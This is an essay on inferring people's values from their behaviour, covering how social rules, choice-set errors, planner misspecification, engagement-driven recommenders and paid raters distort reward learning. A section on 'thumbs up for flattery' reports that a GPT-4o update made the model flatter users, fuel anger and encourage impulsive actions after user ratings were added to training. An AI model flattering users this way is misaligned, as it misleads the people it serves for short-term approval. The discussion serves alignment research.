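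After the same dinner, the first assistant's estimate falls only from 99.3% to 98.7%. It would need eight dinners like this one to conclude that she probably likes apples.

Even if the second assistant initially gives the rule only a 1% chance, an unbroken run of refusals gradually makes the rule more probable, because under the Boltzmann formula someone who merely disliked apples would occasionally take one. The assistant will put the probability that Maria dislikes apples at 95% after five refusals, but at only 54% after twenty. An assistant that initially gives the rule no chance at all will instead keep raising the probability that she dislikes apples.

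A third assistant could make the opposite assumption. In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, a system infers the unstated constraints that experts obey (reviewed by Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024, in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*). *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that such methods take the reward function as known. If the third assistant treats Maria's liking for apples as certain and gives the rule even odds, five refusals raise the probability that the rule exists to 99.9%. Two systems can therefore become almost certain of different explanations for the same five dinners, one based on her taste and the other on her manners.

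### How people allow for rules

People seem to consider both tastes and rules when they interpret behaviour. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, told 200 Americans about someone who might drop litter in the street and a diner who might not return a tray. Participants judged how likely it was that a rule existed and what the characters wanted. For litter, a model that included both rules and desires matched their judgements much better than one with desires alone (a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.77). For trays, the two models did about equally well. Participants also thought a rule more likely if a bystander objected when someone broke it, and a record of Maria's own choices would leave out such objections.

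*Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from six experiments with 1,554 participants. In one story, two people bite from the same burrito. Participants took this as stronger evidence that the pair wanted the food when their relationship was formal than when it was close, because sharing is more awkward in a formal relationship. If the pair walked away instead, participants were more confident that they hadn't wanted the burrito when they were close friends. A model that included social discomfort reproduced these judgements almost perfectly, while a model without it gave nearly the same answer for every relationship.

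Because the characters were fictional, these experiments couldn't test whether people infer strangers' desires correctly. But they show that an ordinary observer wouldn't reason like the first assistant.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) built simulated agents that reason this way. The agents gather apples, and each assumes that the others may be following shared rules while pursuing their own interests. If an agent passes up apples in another agent's territory, a newcomer can infer a rule against taking them. This is easier than the shopping assistant's task because every agent in the simulation gains from eating apples.

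### A price for Tom

The first assistant would make a similar mistake about Maria's friendship with Tom if it valued friends and money on one scale. Suppose she refuses $1 million to end the friendship, then $2 million, $10 million and $100 million. Each refusal suggests that the friendship is worth more to her than the offer, so the assistant keeps raising its estimate. The final estimate depends mostly on the largest offer anyone happened to make and the highest price its designers allowed it to consider.

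The assistant might then apply this price to choices in which nobody is buying or selling a friend. If it values Tom at $100 million, it should be willing to spend $1 million of Maria's money to cut the risk of losing him by one percentage point. If a firm in a distant city offers her a job that pays $30,000 more a year, the assistant might not tell her about it, because the friendship probably wouldn't survive the move.

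Suppose Maria hears about the job anyway and takes it. The assistant could conclude that she made a mistake, that the job has some hidden benefit worth about $100 million, or that she chooses so erratically that her earlier refusals were weak evidence of what she values. Raz would reject all three explanations because, on his view, she had never put a price on Tom.

An assistant that allowed for a rule against selling friends would learn as little from the offers as from the single apples. Maria's choice about the job would be the first to reveal much about how she weighs Tom against the rest of her life, so it would be informative in the same way as the dinner with two apples.

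### When the system has the wrong menu

The first assistant thought that Maria was choosing between an apple and nothing, but the rule had left her only one acceptable option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this kind of mistake choice set misspecification. In their example, flashy packaging makes a shopper notice only the smaller, more expensive of two packets of peanuts. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

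To find out which mistakes do the most harm, they simulated a person and a robot in four grids of 20 by 20 squares, with lava on some squares. The person demonstrated the best route from a randomly drawn menu of routes starting in the top left corner. The robot knew how much the person valued reaching the goal in the opposite corner, and had to infer how they felt about lava and about each extra step. It made this inference once using the person's real menu and once using a wrong one. The researchers then measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did by the person's true rewards after learning with the wrong menu than with the real one.

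They defined five classes of error and ran 24 cases of each. "Best option" here means the best on either menu.

| Class | The robot's menu | Where the best option is | Usual effect on the robot's confidence | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Omits real options | On both menus | Too confident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds false options | On both menus | Not confident enough | −0.04 |
| A3 | Omits some and adds others | On both menus | Too confident | 0.00 |
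| B2 | Adds false options | Only on the robot's menu | Not confident enough | 0.23 |
| B3 | Omits some and adds others | Only on the robot's menu | Varies | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, because the mistake often made no difference to the robot's route. Swapping the two menus turns an A1 case into an A2 case, and vice versa. The person picks the same route either way, so any harm in the original case becomes an equal benefit in the swapped one.

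B3 was far worse, with regret reaching 24.7 in one case. Suppose a person has only two routes, both long and full of lava, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot doesn't know about the worse route and wrongly believes that shorter, safer ones were available. It concludes that the person prefers long routes full of lava, which is the opposite of the truth. This reversal happens when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot believes were available.

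Freedman and colleagues point out that this can happen only in B3, as long as the person has more than one option. The last apple belongs to class B2, but it doesn't meet that condition, because the rule leaves Maria only the option of taking nothing. For someone who likes apples, that is the worst option on the assistant's menu, so the assistant also infers the opposite of the truth.

They suggest that designers err on the side of giving the robot a large menu, since this makes B3 less likely. That seems sensible if people overlook options more or less at random. It is riskier when people follow rules, because a rule often excludes the option a person would otherwise have liked best.

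This was a small study with simulated people and randomly drawn menus. In one further test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the robot assumed they had also considered a route that avoided the lava by never reaching the goal. This single, plausible mistake about the menu led to substantial regret (0.67). Two years later, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) noted that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and that researchers had still done little work on the consequences.

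### When the system has the wrong model of the person

A system can know what options someone has and still misunderstand how they choose. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious paper and leaves it until the last day. A system that assumes she plans rationally, apart from random mistakes, is very confident after six days that she doesn't care about the paper. When she finally writes it, the system concludes that her choices were mostly random, and its estimate of how much she cares returns roughly to where it started. A system that allows for procrastination never becomes confident that she doesn't care. Allowing for procrastination helps this system in the same way that allowing for a rule about apples helped the assistant.

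Accurate predictions don't rule out such mistakes. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A system that infers this person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly, but it will wrongly predict that they'll carry on when a shortcut appears. Similarly, the first assistant correctly predicts every time that Maria will leave the last apple.

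*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that wrongly assuming a person was Boltzmann-rational did much more damage than the person's irrationality itself. For example, someone who looks only four steps ahead may walk towards a small reward because they can't see a larger one. A learning system can allow for this if it correctly models how far ahead they look. Otherwise, it infers that they didn't want the larger reward very much.

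No model of a person will ever be perfect, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the rewards a system infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions can vary continuously, there is always some possible person who behaves almost exactly as the system expects but whose rewards it gets badly wrong. However, this person's behaviour has to differ from the model at precisely the actions in the record, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

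They also proved a more encouraging result. Suppose a person's choices respond to their rewards in a regular way, so that raising the reward for chocolate never makes them switch from chocolate to vanilla. Under a precise version of this assumption, the average error in the inferred rewards is at most proportional to the error in the system's model of how the person chooses. They tested this on simulated people with various biases and on recordings of ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash. As the researchers moved the system's model closer to how people played, its estimate of where the players were trying to land improved.

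This is good evidence that better models of ordinary mistakes are worth having, but it gives little reassurance about choices that follow rules. The first assistant expects someone who likes apples to take the last one 73% of the time, and Maria never does, so its model is more than slightly wrong. The guarantee also holds only if choices respond to rewards, and when one apple is left in the basket, Maria's choice doesn't depend on whether she likes apples.

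### Recommenders that learn from attention

Steinhardt and Evans's examples are imaginary, but companies already run systems that infer what people want from what they do. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). It treated these actions as signs that a user wanted to see the tweet.

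Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even for a platform that only wants to make its users happy. In their model, a user's impulsive side sometimes moves on to the next item before her thoughtful side can decide whether to stop. The expected length of a session and its value to her thoughtful side are

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

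value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here q is the probability, after each item, that she still wants more, and p is the probability that she continues on impulse whether or not she does. An item is worth v on average while she still wants more and nothing afterwards. W is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8. If impulse plays no part, she watches five items on average and gains 5. The platform could make its content interesting for longer, so that q rises to 0.9. She would then watch ten items and gain 10. Or it could make the content harder to put down, so that p rises from 0 to 5/6. She would again watch ten items, but she would waste her time on half of them and gain nothing overall. A platform that measures only average session length can't tell these two changes apart. If p rises any further, she is better off staying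 away, so engagement may climb steadily on a platform that maximises it until she suddenly quits.

Milli and colleagues looked for a gap between engagement and what users say they want. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had selected for each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the most recent tweets varied.

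| Compared with the most recent tweets, those the algorithm selected | Difference |
|---|---|
| expressed more anger | +0.47 |
| were more partisan | +0.24 |
| expressed more hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| left readers feeling worse about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| were slightly more often the kind users said they wanted, counting all tweets | +0.06 |
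| were less often the kind users said they wanted, counting only political tweets | −0.18 |

Engagement was of some use as a guide, since users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall. It failed mainly on politics. Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site, which suggests that angry political tweets hold the attention of people who would rather not see them.

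When the researchers re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted, the result was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, and their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Some users may also have said they didn't want angry tweets because that was the respectable answer.

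Recommenders also influence which options users see, and then learn from what users choose. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) warns that a system can confuse what people like with what they have been able to see. Suppose a platform shows opera videos only to the 100 users out of 1,000 who seem likely to watch them, and 90 do. Opera then has a success rate of 90%, but if none of the other 900 users would have watched, the rate among all users would be only 9%. This error comes from how the platform collects its data, so it would arise even if every user chose thoughtfully. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) develops a way to bound what people would have chosen if the platform had not used predictions of their choices to decide which options to show them.

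Social rules affect engagement too. Someone may "like" every photograph of a cousin's baby because it would be rude not to, and the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok were still using it. A recommender that corrects only for impulse would treat these actions as evidence of what people value.

### Raters who follow instructions

Companies that train language models on human ratings usually give paid raters written guidelines. Suppose the guidelines tell Maria, a rater, to prefer answers that send people with chest pain to a doctor. One answer does this in stiff, official prose. Another is warm and well written but never mentions doctors. Maria likes the second answer better, but she picks the first because her job is to follow the guidelines.

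Maria's choice is poor evidence of her own taste, but the company hired her to apply a standard. The problem starts if the system uses what it has learned in situations the standard doesn't cover. From enough choices like hers, a model could learn that people prefer stiff prose, or that they want a medical warning with a pasta recipe. A rule that covered only some menus would then look like a general taste, as it did with the apples.

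Raters also have to interpret their instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own reading consistently, so checking whether raters contradict themselves won't reveal the difference. A company that mistakes these different readings for a disagreement about values might build a separate model for each group, when clearer instructions would have been enough.

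Some answers reflect neither a rule nor a preference. A rater with no view about which of two routine greetings is better still has to pick one. Ghafouri and colleagues found that, for 18.6% of prompts, excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful. Excluding them also moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. Many verdicts therefore depended on which raters the analyst kept, though we can't tell from this which verdicts were right. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

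Raters may not notice if somebody changes their answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which Johansson and colleagues secretly swapped people's choices between pictures of faces. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and confidently explained choices they had never made. The paper applies the same test to people who rate AI systems' answers.

Researchers can also try to change how raters choose instead of changing the preference model. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tests ways of getting people to choose as the learning algorithm assumes they do. Rewording the question helped, but the effect was statistically significant only for some preference models in some settings. Such methods could make the inferred rewards more accurate, but they also give raters one more rule to follow, so a good fit between the raters'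 choices and the model is no longer evidence that people naturally choose that way.

### Thumbs up for flattery

ChatGPT's users have no guidelines for pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

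OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether answers are correct and whether they follow the Model Spec, its description of how its models should behave. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery, and says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment of several changes made at the same time, so it doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said more simply that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

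A small number of users tried the update before its release and seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. These testers were very familiar with the Model Spec, which explicitly discourages flattery. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because of the users' positive response. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

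No rule required users to press thumbs up. They probably enjoyed the praise, at least for the moment, and they couldn't compare a flattering answer with a franker one they never saw. The testers, who were judging the model against a written standard, came closer to spotting the problem. So choices made without rules aren't always better evidence of what serves people than choices made under rules.

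### Correcting the wrong mistake

Alice would probably be glad of a reminder on the second day, and the user who watches ten videos might welcome a prompt to stop after five, because their choices went against what they themselves wanted. Maria and the shopper with the flashy peanuts made no such mistake. In the shopper's case, the robot only needs to learn which packets she noticed.

A designer who treats every surprising choice as a bias would therefore fail Maria in a new way. The assistant might detect that she takes an apple from a basket of two but not from a basket of one, attribute this to shyness, and ask the host to save her the last one. An assistant that had learned to respect rules might make the opposite mistake with Alice, inferring that she has a principle against working before the final day and saying nothing while she misses her deadline.

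## Can more data or better models separate values from rules and errors?

An assistant that knew Maria was being polite and Alice was procrastinating could leave Maria alone and send Alice a reminder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no record of behaviour, however long, is enough for an assistant to learn this difference unless its designers also assume something about how people choose.

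### A planner for every reward function

They describe a person as a pair. The reward function R represents what she wants, and the planner p turns it into behaviour, including her mistakes. Together they produce her policy π:

p(R) = π

Suppose an observer knows Maria's whole policy and can predict what she would do in every situation. Watching her longer would add nothing, but the observer would still have to split the policy into its two parts. This is like knowing that two numbers multiply to 12 and trying to work out which numbers they are.

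Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs that policy. Under this planner, Maria would behave exactly as she does whether she loved apples, hated them or cared only about stamps.

They also construct three "degenerate" pairs, so called because they fit a person's behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it:

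| Reward function | Planner | What this implies about Maria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Outputs her policy, whatever the rewards | She wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | She always does what she least wants to do |

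This matters for any system that acts for her. The system's regret is how far its result falls short of the best it could have achieved, measured by her true rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that however the system acts, its regret would be at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

Suppose a system must decide only whether to stock Maria's kitchen with apples, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. Buying apples risks the maximum regret of 2, because she might score apples at −1 and no apples at 1. Not buying them carries the same risk, because her scores might be the reverse. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, and no other strategy can guarantee less. So without any assumption about the planner, a system that had watched Maria all her life could guarantee her no better result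 than a coin toss.

### Why simpler explanations don't help

When many theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue in three steps that this preference doesn't eliminate the strange planners. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function.

No pair that fits Maria can be much simpler than her policy, because applying the pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. Written as a program, each degenerate pair is only slightly longer than the policy. The second pair in the table, for example, needs the policy, a line that scores its choices at 1, and a line that picks the highest score. The degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest that fit.

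The third step is a conjecture that Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They think a sensible pair contains much more information than the policy, because it must also specify which choices are mistakes and how bad they are. For example, experimenters have found that irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affect how much they will pay for goods. A sensible planner would have to specify how large this bias is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

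Even if the conjecture is wrong, the sensible pair can be at most a few lines simpler than a degenerate one. A critic might object that the sensible pair describes behaviour very efficiently, since "she wants to get to work" summarises thousands of turns of the steering wheel. But a degenerate pair takes only a few more lines than the shortest program for the policy, even if that program works by computing the sensible pair first.

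The most worrying alternative reverses both parts of the sensible pair. Every reward gets a minus sign, and the planner flips the signs back before it does anything else. The behaviour is identical, and the program is two minus signs longer. Maria mostly gets what she wants, with some lapses, under the sensible pair, but mostly gets the opposite under the reversed one. A system that served her reversed rewards would do her as much harm as it could.

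A program's length depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character, but they would already have to know which pair was sensible. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either.

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Behaviour can't establish these assumptions, because pairs of reward functions and decision rules that violate them fit the behaviour equally well.

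### How strong do the assumptions have to be?

The theorem covers planners that nobody would seriously attribute to a person, so a weak assumption might exclude most of them. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. She calls his bet. She may want the money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

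They note that in practice we could find out by watching Alice play when she knows Bob's cards. This works only if we assume she tries to get what she wants, but few people would object to that. We could also examine how she decides, for instance whether she works out the odds or studies Bob's manner. The theorem is only about behaviour, so it doesn't rule this out, but we would need to know what each step in her thinking stood for.

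Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested the limits of such assumptions. They simulated people walking around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to small rewards on the way to larger ones. The researchers then trained a neural network to infer both the rewards and how the simulated people planned from 8,000 examples.

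Their first assumption was that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This excludes a planner that changes arbitrarily from one grid to the next, but it doesn't exclude the reversed pair, because a planner can flip the signs of the rewards in every grid. They therefore added a second assumption. In one version, they assumed people plan fairly well and started the network with a planner that imitated a perfect one. In another, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the examples.

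To score each method, they planned a route using the inferred rewards and measured how much of the available reward it earned. These are averages over 12 kinds of simulated people:

| How the system treated the planner | Share of available reward earned |
|---|---|
| Assumed that people choose perfectly | 67% |
| Assumed that people are Boltzmann-rational | 80% |
| Learned the planner, starting from a nearly perfect one | 86% |
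| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, with no such start | 3% |

The system in the last row still predicted moves well. When the simulated person planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves on grids with new walls, compared with 64% for the system that started from a nearly perfect planner. The more accurate system had still learned almost nothing about what people wanted, which is the problem the theorem describes.

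Learning the planner also introduced errors, because the network only approximated it. For people who planned perfectly, an exact planner earned 98% of the reward, compared with 87% for the one learned from known rewards. But the exact planner earned only 9% when people chose with some randomness. Shah and colleagues recommend a compromise between flexible learning and relying on what psychologists already know about bias.

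Assuming that people plan fairly well is enough to settle whether Alice wants to win at poker, but not whether Maria likes apples. If Maria's reward function depends only on fruit, assuming that she chooses well implies that she would rather have nothing than the last apple. To avoid this mistake, the designer has to assume something about manners as well as competence.

### Watching people in more places

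When the planner is known, a second environment can be very informative, as with Miriam and the new strain of flu. Demonstrations are expensive, so *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops ways to choose the environments that reveal the most. Rawat and Rust describe a related result, in which sufficiently varied environments guarantee that an inferred reward function will work in new ones, even if the function isn't fully determined.

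If the planner is unknown, varied observations still help rule out explanations that merely list what someone did. A list of what Maria cooked in ten kitchens doesn't predict what she would cook in an eleventh, whereas "she likes spicy food and hates washing up" does. But the reversed pair predicts the same behaviour as the original in every kitchen, so no amount of watching Maria could distinguish them. An observer would have to exclude the reversed pair by assumption.

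### Starting with people whose goals are known

Another way to learn how people choose is to watch them when we already know what they want. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on many tasks for which they had both the behaviour and the true rewards. The network learned to infer rewards from behaviour without any model of how people choose.

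They tested it on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In some tests, the demonstrator always reached for a point on the opposite side from the goal. A method that assumes the demonstrator is competent would infer the wrong goal, but the network learned to correct for the reversal. In a harder test, the robot had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrator only gestured towards the destination. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Three methods that imitate demonstrations made no progress. The network also did almost as well as possible on Shah and colleagues' grids.

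This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the known rewards are evidence that doesn't come from behaviour. They show whether a demonstrator is pursuing the goal or avoiding it, so they exclude the reversed pair.

Schwarzer and colleagues also proved that with enough data and a suitable network, the inferred rewards approach the average of the possible rewards, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. That is the best estimate the behaviour allows, but it may still be poor. Suppose half the guests in the training data like apples (+1), half dislike them (−1), and all of them politely leave the last one. The network will give apples a score of 0 for every guest who leaves the last one. This is much better than becoming 99% sure that Maria dislikes apples, but the score still doesn't show whether she likes them.

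The method requires people to behave the same way after training as they did during it. It can also need a lot of data. In the pick-up task, with a demonstrator who circled the wrong spot, the robot closed 78% of the distance when the network had 1,280 training tasks with 10,000 reward labels each, but 2% when it had 80 tasks with 100 labels each.

A bigger obstacle is finding cases where the rewards are known. In a simulation, programmers decide what each state is worth, but nobody can look up what Tom is worth to Maria. Designers could train a model on occasions when her goal is obvious, such as catching a train, and hope that she decides about friends in the same way. Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different kinds of task. For example, someone who is careless about catching trains may never be careless about friends.

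### What a small error can cost

The designers may end up with a planner that is nearly right. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. An observer who assumes that people are Boltzmann-rational will correctly infer which policies are best for someone if, in every situation, her best actions are the ones she takes most often. This holds even if the observer doesn't know how reliably she chooses. By contrast, a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates no error.

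The student with nine days to finish a tedious paper does not meet this condition, because on most of those days the most common action is to put the paper off. If the reward function covers only fruit, Maria does not meet it either when there is one apple in the basket.

Skalse and Abate also found that an observer must have exactly the right discount factor to be sure of inferring the right policies. They presumed that a slightly wrong one would lead to roughly the right result, but later proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that it may not. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies in the same order. However small the error in the discount factor, the inferred rewards can be about 0.5 away from the true ones, which makes the two nearly unrelated. Small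 errors about where actions lead can have the same effect.

Shaping can turn a small error in the assumed discount factor into a large error in the inferred rewards. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.95 can add shaping terms of any size to the inferred rewards without changing the predicted behaviour, because the terms cancel. If Maria's real discount factor is 0.96, they don't quite cancel. For a state she reaches after one step, 1% of the shaping number Φ is left over. If Φ is 1,000, the remaining 10 units could outweigh everything she cares about.

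Hong and colleagues' limit on the error in the inferred rewards also applies when the discount factor is slightly wrong, but it concerns a different problem from Skalse and Abate's. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and in their experiments the system had to learn only one number, such as the position of a landing pad. These restrictions rule out a huge shaping term, whereas Skalse and Abate allow any reward function.

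Skalse and Abate object that there is rarely a single best fit in practice. They also criticise measuring error by the numerical difference between rewards. Two reward functions that give an apple 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically almost the same, but the first favours buying apples and the second avoiding them.

Hong and colleagues' result is reassuring if a system only has to infer something narrow, such as where a pilot wants to land. Designers who want to infer everything someone cares about can take little reassurance from it, because they can't reduce all of that to a few numbers without leaving things out.

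Designers can at least avoid relying on one arbitrary reward function. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) point out that most methods pick any reward function that fits the observed choices and treat it as the true one. They propose considering all the functions that fit and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss. Suppose a bag of apples could be worth either 1 or −1 to Maria, and half a bag half as much. Buying a whole bag or none could leave her 1 unit worse off than the best choice, while buying half a bag limits the loss to 0.5. If even the smallest worst-case loss is too high, the system needs more information before it acts.

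This caution is useful only after the designers have ruled out the absurd possibilities. If the reversed reward function is still a candidate, the system can again do no better than choose at random.

### Learning the rules along with the values

Some researchers use constraint inference to learn rules directly. The method takes a person's goal as known, as the assistant did when it took Maria's liking for apples as certain. Suppose a courier is known to care only about time, but takes a three-minute detour around a school every day. An observer can infer that he follows a rule against driving past the school. Without knowing his goal, the observer couldn't tell whether he was following a rule or preferred the other street.

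Knowing the goal doesn't show how strict the rule is. A courier who would never pass the school and one who would pass it to save an hour both take a three-minute detour. The observer needs to see what they do on a day when the detour takes an hour to tell them apart.

Cavalcante Siebert, Mercuur and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Confidence in the Estimation of Values and Norms*, estimated values and norms together. They used the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything. The simulated proposers chose their demands by this formula:

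demand = w × (demand based on values) + (1 − w) × (demand based on the norm)

The value-based demand depends on how much the proposer cares about wealth compared with fairness. The norm-based demand is usually halfway between the highest demand others have accepted and the lowest they have rejected. The weight w is how much the proposer follows her own values instead of the norm.

Suppose others have accepted a demand for 500 out of 1,000 and rejected one for 700, so the norm is 600, and a proposer demands 640. Her values might favour 700 with a weight of 0.4, or 650 with a weight of 0.8, since both give 640 when the rest of the weight is on the norm. If the other player rejects this demand, the norm falls to 570. She would then demand 622 in the first case and 634 in the second, so her next demand shows which case is true. If the norm had stayed at 600, she would have kept demanding 640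 in both cases.

Even when the observer knew the formula and had watched ten rounds, only 57% of cases had a single solution. When Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues let the observer play further rounds against the proposer, this rose to 87%, but it took about eight more rounds on average. Asking the proposer what she would have demanded if an earlier round had gone differently raised it to 84% with about two questions. When the observer could set the norm directly, it was 97%.

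They had calibrated the simulated players to data from thousands of human decisions, but they didn't test the method on people. The task was also easier than the shopping assistant's, with two values, one norm and a known formula for combining them. But the study shows that an observer can separate a value from a norm by watching what happens when the norm changes.

Oldenburg and Tan's simulated apple-gatherers learned from their neighbours instead, on the assumption that everyone in the group had the same rules. This assumption is reasonable for etiquette but less so for a promise Maria made to her mother.

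A shared rule may also differ from what the group wants. A newcomer to Riyadh who used this method might infer a rule that wives stay at home. The rule could describe the men's behaviour accurately even though most of them privately disagreed with it. A system that treated the rule as their shared value could help keep it in place.

### Could a language model supply the assumptions?

Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text in which people explain, excuse and criticise each other's behaviour. Much of that text relies on the kind of assumptions Armstrong and Mindermann think people share, so nobody has to write them out as a program. For example, a model's output can include the suggestion that guests often leave the last apple, or that someone who puts off a paper for eight days probably still wants to finish it.

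The theorem still applies to text, because writing is also behaviour. A planner that makes people write the opposite of what they want would fit everything people have written. To learn about values from text, designers have to assume that people mostly mean what they write. That seems reasonable, though less safe where a topic is embarrassing or a rule discourages honesty.

Robotics researchers already use pretrained models to fill in what a person leaves unsaid. Schwarzer and colleagues cite work, some as recent as 2026, in which such models turn a written instruction into rewards for a robot. But the shopping assistant has to work out what Maria wants without being given an instruction.

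Armstrong and Mindermann also give reasons to doubt that people share one set of assumptions for a model to learn. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In another, people disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of questions can affect how people assess their own values. So whether a model attributes Maria's refusal to manners, taste or shyness may depend on whose writing it learned from and how the designer words the question.

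A language model may therefore be more useful for suggesting rules than for deciding which one Maria follows. It might suggest that guests leave the last apple, or that they don't eat until the host does. If there are two apples in the basket and the host hasn't started, the first rule lets Maria take one and the second doesn't. The assistant can test these rules against what she does, but if her family has a custom that nobody has written about, the model may not suggest the right rule.

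## Would it be better to ask people, or to learn their reasons?

If Maria's family has its own custom about fruit, the shopping assistant could find out by asking her why she left the apple. Suppose she says she would have loved it, but it was the last one. The assistant can learn about both her taste and the rule from that answer, which it couldn't do from her choices at five dinners.

The manners that kept Maria from taking the apple also affect what she says about it, so how much an assistant should believe her depends on who else is listening. After the five dinners, the assistant that allowed for a rule gave a 45% chance to her liking apples. Suppose that in private, 80% of people who like apples would say so, and 10% of people who dislike them would say they like them. If Maria says in private that she likes apples, the chance rises to 87%. In front of the host, though, a guest who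 dislikes apples may claim to like them to avoid criticising the fruit. If 60% of such guests would do this, the chance rises only to 52%.

People can also be sincerely wrong about their reasons. In Johansson's experiments with pictures of faces, people confidently explained choices they had never made. Other answers are too vague to help. If Maria said that Tom isn't for sale, her answer would fit nearly every explanation of her refusal. Asking her for a price would probably just produce a protest answer. It would be more useful to ask whether it would be a mistake to save the money from the thief if doing so would end the friendship. Her answer could help show whether she ranks Tom above the money or thinks the two are incomparable.

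### Choices with reasons attached

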